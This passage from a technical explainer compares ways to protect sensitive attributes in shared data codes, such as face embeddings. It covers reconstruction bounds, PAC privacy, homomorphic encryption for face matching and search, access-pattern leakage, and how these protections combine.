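In the three-bit example, a linear attacker can do no better than answer 0.5 for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. The best attacker makes no errors, so $\epsilon_A$ is also 0.25 and the bound correctly falls to zero. But calculating $\epsilon_A$ requires knowing something about the best attacker. Welfert and colleagues derive formulas for $\epsilon_A$ under assumptions such as normally distributed features within each group. A designer who can't justify such an assumption for face codes can't use the bound to certify the encoder.

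### Limits on rebuilding the input

Other bounds concern reconstruction. Carlini and colleagues showed that useful encodings generally can't make any two records indistinguishable, so later researchers tried to guarantee only that nobody can reconstruct a record accurately.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, consider a smooth encoder that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its output. Let $J(x)$ be the table of how much each number in the code changes when each pixel of the photograph $x$ changes slightly. The *Fisher information* of the code is

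$$I(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}J(x)^{\top}J(x).$$

It is large when a small change to the photograph changes the code by much more than the noise does. A second matrix, $S$, describes what the attacker knows about photographs in general. For a photograph of $d$ pixels, the average squared error per pixel of any attacker is at least

$$\frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Tr} I(x)]+\operatorname{Tr} S},$$

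where the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. The attacker may know the encoder and the distribution of photographs.

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replace this with

$$\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

The eigenvalues of the Fisher information measure how well the code preserves different patterns of change across the pixels. Suppose there are two pixels, the eigenvalues are 1 and 99, and the attacker has no prior knowledge, so $S=0$. The older bound is 2/(1 + 99), or 0.02, and the newer one is (1/1 + 1/99)/2, or about 0.505. The code preserves one pattern well and the other badly, and the older bound misses most of the loss because it adds the eigenvalues before inverting them.

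#### Encoders without noise

Many encoders add no noise, which makes both of these bounds zero. For these encoders, Hwang and colleagues derive another bound that counts only the input patterns that never affect the encoder's output.

Discarding information makes reconstruction harder only if the attacker can't guess what is missing. For example, an encoder might output only the sum of two pixels and ignore their difference. If the pixels are independent and normally distributed with variance 0.04, the bound is 0.02 per pixel, which equals the error of the best attacker. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal, so their difference varies little. If the variance in the ignored direction were only 0.0004, the bound would fall to 0.0002 per pixel.

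#### The smoothed-image assumption

The proofs require the probability of a photograph to change smoothly as its pixels change, which isn't true of real photographs. Both studies therefore add Gaussian noise to the images before encoding them, and the bounds apply to reconstructing the noisy images.

Maeng and colleagues' bound held on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 when this noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. When they reduced it to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an attack did better than the bound allows. They suspect that their estimate of the attacker's prior knowledge, $S$, failed.

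Hwang and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1 and estimated $S$ with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their estimates sometimes violated a known mathematical limit, though less often than the earlier method's. If an estimate of $S$ is too low, the bound overstates the protection.

After smoothing, the bound also applies to error against the smoothed picture rather than the original. An attacker who recovered the original perfectly would still have an average squared error of 0.01 against the smoothed version, because that is the variance of the added noise. A bound of 0.01 or less therefore does not rule out perfect recovery of the original.

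#### Tests on digits and small photographs

Hwang and colleagues tested linear encoders and the first layers of neural networks against two kinds of attack. One searches for an image that would produce the observed code, and the other trains a network to turn codes into images. For linear encoders on artificial Gaussian data, they could calculate the best possible attack, and its error matched the bound exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack had an error below the bounds at the chosen settings. The bounds were generally tighter for linear encoders and early layers than for deeper, trained layers.

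The noise-free bound might not hold against attacks stronger than the ones used to choose its eigenvalue threshold. Estimated eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats those below the threshold as zero. Attacks violated the bound when the threshold was 1% of the largest eigenvalue, while a threshold of zero gave a bound that held but was very loose. Hwang and colleagues chose 0.01%, which gave the tightest bounds that their attacks did not break.

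They also bounded LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person. No attack violated this bound at the chosen settings, but attacks on encoders without noise did at the 1% threshold. The bound was also loose and hardly changed as the code got shorter.

On MNIST, some digits remained recognisable even when the squared-error bound was within about 0.5% of its value for a code that reveals nothing. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues averaged all the training images of each digit. The average 7, 1 or 0 closely resembled many individual examples, so an attacker who knows only the label can produce a good copy. Any code that lets a server read the digit must reveal that label. Averaging did not produce good copies on CIFAR-10, where pictures of cats, for example, vary too much for their average to resemble any one of them.

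#### High pixel error with a known attribute

Maeng and colleagues state that preventing accurate reconstruction does not necessarily stop an attacker from inferring a property of the input. In one of their experiments, they split a CIFAR-10 classifier at a late layer and added enough noise to make reconstruction hard. The server still recognised the kind of object 92.35% of the time, compared with 92.70% for the original network. If the kind of object had been the sensitive attribute, an attacker could have inferred it this accurately using the server's ordinary classifier.

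The bounds are also averages over a population, so an attacker may rebuild some people's photographs much more accurately than average. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) lets the designer measure reconstruction error in features other than pixels. However, it bounds what a model trained with differential privacy reveals about its training records, not what a shared code reveals about its input.

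### PAC privacy

*PAC Privacy* (2022) proposes a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that can cover either reconstruction or attribute inference. The designer specifies the data distribution and what counts as a successful attack, such as correctly guessing a person's gender. The guarantee limits how much the release can raise the best attacker's chance of success.

If that chance is $p_0$ before the release and $p$ afterwards, then

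$$p\log_2\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\ \le\ \text{mutual information between data and release}.$$

With a limit of 0.1 bits, an attacker could guess gender with at most about 68% accuracy, up from 50%, and could pick the right person out of 1,024 at most about 2.9% of the time. The bank would need a limit of at least 8.5 bits to identify 90% of those people, but any limit of one bit or more allows an attacker to infer gender with certainty.

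*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) describes how to set Gaussian noise from the covariance of the outputs, which a designer can estimate by running the system on many simulated inputs, without analysing the encoder's internals. The method needs little noise when the output hardly depends on the secret, but codes are supposed to differ between people. For a code of 64 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, limiting the total leakage to 0.1 bits would take noise with a standard deviation about 21 times that of each coordinate.

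Unlike the guarantee of differential privacy, this one depends on the assumed distribution. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), a study of text generation, points out that noise set for an attacker who has seen no earlier releases is not enough against one who learns from them. The bank's server would be the second kind of attacker, since it receives a new code at every login.

In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) studied whether others could train models directly on encoded records while both the records and the encoding function stay secret. They report much better trade-offs than earlier methods of calculating privacy, but they measured protection against reconstruction and against detecting whether a record was in the data, not against inferring a chosen attribute. Hwang and colleagues say that nobody has tested PAC privacy's reconstruction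 bounds against realistic attacks.

### What a certificate for a split would have to cover

A certificate for a learned split would have to specify the sensitive attribute and state a limit on how well anyone could infer it. A limit for gender does not apply to age. With four ethnic groups, FARE can repeat its calculation for each pair, with a smaller allowance for error in each calculation.

The certificate must also cover everything the recipient gets, taken together. In the parity example, separate certificates for each bit would be correct but useless. The calculation must use the exact values that leave the phone, after any rescaling, and include repeated codes from the same person. If the recipient knows the diagnosis, the certificate must account for that. FARE can do this by counting people with and without the disease separately.

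To apply FARE to an existing split, a designer could sort the public codes into a few clusters and release only the cluster number. Jovanović and colleagues tried grouping census records into 2 to 500 clusters. They could calculate certificates, but both the measured gaps and the certified limits were much worse than with their decision tree, because the clustering did not use the attribute.

Finally, the sample must come from the people who will use the system. When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and tested it on 2016 data, the results were somewhat worse. If a clinic switched its app's users from students to pensioners, it would need a new count based on pensioners, even if the encoder stayed the same.

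## Encryption, and the three protections side by side

The public part of a split code stays readable, so anyone who receives it can train a classifier on it. Encryption leaves every attribute in the code but makes the code unreadable without a secret key. This hides gender, age and every other attribute, including ones the designers didn't think to list.

### What a ciphertext hides

Many recent systems use an encryption scheme called CKKS. A toy version with single numbers shows the idea. The key is a secret number $s$. To encrypt a value $m$, the phone picks a random number $a$ and a small random error $e$, and computes

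$$b = a\,s + 10\,m + e \pmod{1000},$$

which means keeping only the last three digits. The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. For example, if $s=37$, $m=3$, $a=412$ and $e=1$, then $a\,s$ ends in 244 and $b$ is 275. The key holder subtracts 244, gets 31, divides by ten and rounds to 3. To anyone else, 275 looks like a random number.

An attacker could break the toy scheme by trying all 1,000 keys. CKKS replaces the numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients. Its security depends on the *Ring Learning with Errors* assumption that nobody can distinguish such pairs from random ones in a feasible time. A classifier that guessed gender from ciphertexts better than chance would distinguish them from random data and so break the assumption. The same reasoning applies to every other attribute. The assumption is unproven, and if someone refuted it, they could read any ciphertexts that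 thieves had kept.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) point out in *IDFace* that encryption also stops a thief from linking a customer's records across databases. Because the encryption is randomized, two ciphertexts of the same face look unrelated.

### Storage, transit and computing on ciphertexts

Ordinary encryption protects a code on its way to the bank and on the bank's disks. It keeps out an eavesdropper, or a thief who copies the disks but not the key. But the bank's server has to decrypt the code to compare it with another, and can then run any classifier on it.

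*Homomorphic encryption* lets the server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In the toy version, suppose a second ciphertext encrypts 5 with $a=731$ and $e=-2$, which gives $b=95$. The server adds this pair to the first, which encrypts 3, and gets (143, 370) without seeing the 3 or the 5. The key holder computes $143\times37$, keeps the last three digits, 291, and subtracts them from 370. The result is 79, which divided by ten rounds to 8, the sum of 3 and 5.

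Multiplication is also possible but slower, and each multiplication uses up part of a fixed budget. Long calculations need a computationally intensive operation called *bootstrapping* to restore it.

### Matching two encrypted faces

De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support*, describe a system that searches encrypted face codes with an encrypted query:

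1. A trusted enroller encrypts the database with the client's public key and uploads it to the server.
2. The client photographs a face, computes its code and encrypts it with the same key.
3. The server computes the inner product of the query and each stored code, which is their cosine similarity.
4. It then applies a polynomial that is close to 1 for similarities above the threshold and close to 0 below it.
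5. The client decrypts the answer.

Step 3 can be shown with the two-number codes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). A CKKS ciphertext holds many numbers in slots, and the server can multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot, which gives (0.48, 0.48) here. It then rotates a copy of this product by one slot and adds it to the product, so both slots contain the similarity, 0.96. The real codes have 512 numbers each, and the system packs them so that 512 multiplications compare the query with up to 16,384 faces.

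Step 4 protects the database from the client. A client that saw exact scores could send the query (1, 0, …, 0) to learn the first coordinate of every stored code, and 512 such queries would reveal the whole database. De Micheli and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest client could still send such queries and gradually learn about the codes from the yes-or-no answers.

IDFace is instead meant to protect stored face codes from theft. The server receives each new face code unencrypted and compares it with the encrypted database. It sends the encrypted scores to a separate key server, which decrypts them and reports the best match.

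| | De Micheli and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the server sees | Only ciphertexts | The new face code, the encrypted database and the matching identity |
| What the key holder sees | Its own query and the answer (the client holds the key) | Every similarity score (a key server holds the key) |
| What the recipient of the result sees | Whether anyone matches, or which entries match | The best match, if its score is above the threshold |

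Neither arrangement both stops the bank from inferring gender and lets it verify customers safely. In the first, the phone decrypts the answer, so an impostor's phone could report a match. In the second, the bank sees an unencrypted face code at every login. To do both, the bank would need encrypted queries and an independent key holder that decrypts only the final decision. Customers would then have to trust the key holder not to help the bank.

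A system can spread that trust by dividing the key among several parties. *BioZKFHE* (2026) describes encrypted face matching in which the members of a committee recover the result together. The server must also prove that it computed the answer correctly, which ordinary homomorphic encryption does not require. With 10,000 to 20,000 faces, encrypting and matching took around a tenth of a second, while creating and checking the proofs took about 22 seconds.

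### What the key holder can learn

Decryption returns the original code, apart from tiny rounding errors, with every attribute still in it. A gender classifier would work as well on the decrypted code as on one that was never encrypted. Encryption therefore does not protect against the key holder, or against a company that buys the bank and its keys.

The key holder may be able to infer private information without decrypting a code. In IDFace, the operator of the key server sees how similar each new face is to everyone in the database. If the operator also knew which entries belonged to women, they could guess the new person's gender from the closest matches, as in the lookalike attack on protected templates.

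The intended result can also leak private information, as the diagnosis did about smoking. Encryption controls who can read the result, but it doesn't reduce what they can infer from it.

### Secret sharing and trusted hardware

*Secure multiparty computation* splits data among several computers. For example, a phone could split the number 37 into two random-looking shares, 62 and 75, which add up to 137. The last two digits of that sum are the original number. Each server gets one share, which reveals nothing about the number by itself. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, identify this communication as the main overhead of running language models this way. Users must also trust the servers not to pool their shares.

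*Trusted hardware* decrypts data inside a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read. This allows nearly ordinary computation, but users must trust the chip's maker and the software inside the protected area. A flaw in the chip or that software could expose the data, and so could traces such as the timing of memory accesses. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026) combines trusted hardware with homomorphic encryption and reports more than 50 searches a second.

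### What encrypted computation costs

The next table gives recent figures for homomorphic encryption. The times cover computation on the server, and "GPU" means a graphics processor.

| Task | Time | Memory or storage |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an unencrypted face code with 1 million encrypted ones (Kim and colleagues) | 0.13 to 0.75 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.06 without encryption | 4.1 to 6.6 GB, compared with 2 GB |
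| Compare an encrypted face code with 65,536 encrypted ones (De Micheli and colleagues) | About 3 seconds on one GPU | The largest database tested that fitted on a 48 GB GPU |
| Read 128 encrypted tokens with Llama-3-8B, a language model (Fan and colleagues) | 366 seconds on one GPU | 58.9 GiB |

De Micheli and colleagues searched 524,288 faces in 0.22 seconds with eight GPUs. Each GPU still handled 65,536 faces, so most of the speed-up over the 3-second result must come from different hardware or software rather than from dividing the work.

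Encryption barely reduced accuracy. In 2.2 million comparisons of real face codes, the encrypted and unencrypted systems produced different results only once. By contrast, removing gender with TEMPER noticeably lowered the match rate.

Large neural networks still run slowly on encrypted data. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for Llama-3-8B to read 128 encrypted tokens to 94.5 seconds on one GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. It used a different encrypted version of the model from Fan and colleagues, so their times are only roughly comparable. BERT-Base, a much smaller text model, took 15.0 seconds on one GPU and 4.9 on eight. Without encryption, a modern GPU does either task in a small fraction of a second. The Llama times cover only reading the prompt, and writing a reply would take further computation for every token.

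### What the server learns from a faster search

Comparing a query with every record hides which records are relevant, but it takes too long for very large collections. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) searched 1.39 billion image codes in about 6 seconds by sorting them into groups beforehand. The client decrypts the query's similarity to about 1,000 group centres and tells the server which groups to open. The right image was in the top ten results 90% of the time.

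Storing the whole collection as ciphertexts would take 71 to 142 terabytes, compared with about 3 for the original codes. The prototype avoided this by encrypting records when a query needed them.

The server can't read the query, but it sees which groups the client opens. Groups that clients often open together probably contain similar images. An observer could recover 72% of the links between neighbouring groups from these *access patterns* alone. Random decoy groups don't hide the real ones, because the real groups appear every time a client repeats a query while the decoys change. Using the same decoys each time reduced the recovered share to about 2%.

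*More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that access patterns can also reveal sensitive attributes. The attacker runs a server and can't read any records or queries, but sees the identifiers of the records each search returns. The attack calculates the strength of the link between two records by dividing the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. If records 5 and 6 always appear together, their link has strength 1. If four searches returned at least one of records 4 and 5, and only one of those searches returned both, the strength is 0.25.

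The links form groups of similar records, but the attacker doesn't yet know which category each group represents. In a medical database, one group might be heart patients and another skin patients. An attacker who knew the categories of 1% of the records could infer the categories of the others with 84.3% accuracy on one dataset. Accuracy on the other three was 64.9%, 47.0% and 27.8%, so the risk depends heavily on the data.

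One defence is to do the same computation for every query. *Holo-NN* (Gipson, 2026) proposes to reduce the computation this takes by compressing the whole database into one matrix, so that each search is a single encrypted multiplication.

### Encryption and differential privacy in Apple's Photos app

Apple uses encrypted search in Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in users' photos. According to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, the phone encrypts a code of the image, and the server compares the encrypted code with a list of landmarks and returns encrypted results. Only the phone has the key, and the request isn't linked to the user's account. Homomorphic encryption suits this feature better than it suits the bank, because the photo's owner is also the person who needs the answer.

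The feature also uses differential privacy. *Scalable Private Search with Wally*, from Apple's researchers, describes a way to combine it with encryption. Each phone sends a few fake queries along with its real ones, at random times and through an anonymous network. Encryption hides which queries are fake, and the combination gives a differential privacy guarantee. The server can then process only a few database entries per query. The fake queries require extra computation but, unlike noise in the code, they don't make the answer less accurate.

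### Private retrieval without encryption

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect stored text codes without encryption. For each document, a language model writes ten questions or search phrases that the document could answer. The database stores the codes of these queries, in random order, instead of the document's own code. Searches worked about as well as before on most of the datasets tested.

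The inversion attack vec2text then recovered much less of the documents. The average word overlap with the original text fell from 0.91 to 0.27. An attacker who knew the method and combined several recovered queries reached 0.34. These results apply only to the attacks tested and don't guarantee protection against better ones.

The method may also do little to hide sensitive attributes. In one example, the document was about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and several of the generated queries named the disease. An attacker who recovered one of them would learn the diagnosis without recovering the document. This is hard to avoid because a stored query has to reflect the document's subject for a search to find it.

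### The three protections compared

The middle column describes local differential privacy applied to a whole code.

| | Disentangling | Differential privacy | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is kept out | Attackers no better than those in the tests | Every attacker, up to the limit set by $\varepsilon$ | Everyone without the key |
| What is hidden | The chosen attribute | Differences between any two people's data, up to the same limit | The whole code, but not always the access pattern |
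| What the claim rests on | Experiments, or a certificate for some simple encoders | A mathematical proof and correctly added noise | A hardness assumption and trust in the key holder |
| How it fails | A better attacker finds what training missed | $\varepsilon$ is too large, or repeated releases add up | Someone misuses the key, or results and access patterns leak |
| What it costs | Some accuracy, and labelled data for training | Usually most of the code's usefulness | Computing time and memory |
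| Can the recipient use the data freely? | Yes | Yes | No, only the key holder can read the results |

A designer can combine all three by removing the attribute first, adding noise second and encrypting last. Removal comes first because it works best on codes without noise. Noise comes next so that its guarantee covers everything in the code, including whatever removal missed. Encryption comes last because adding noise to a ciphertext could make it impossible to decrypt correctly.

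Removing gender before encryption limits what the key holder can learn, which encryption alone can't do. It can also reduce the resources encryption needs if it shortens the code. By Isozaki and colleagues' formula, storing an encrypted code takes about 205 KB for 512 numbers but only 9 KB for 22. Removing gender would still make the bank reject more customers, so it makes sense only if customers don't fully trust the key holder.

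Noise and encryption work especially well together for statistics about many people. Suppose the clinic wants to know how many of its 10,000 patients smoke. Each patient's phone adds noise to its answer, too little to protect that answer by itself, and encrypts the result. The server adds up the ciphertexts, and a separate key holder decrypts only the total. The combined noise protects each patient, and the estimate can be nearly as accurate as if a trusted collector had seen every answer. But if the server and the key holder worked together, they could decrypt each patient's answer, and the noise in that one answer would be too small to hide it.
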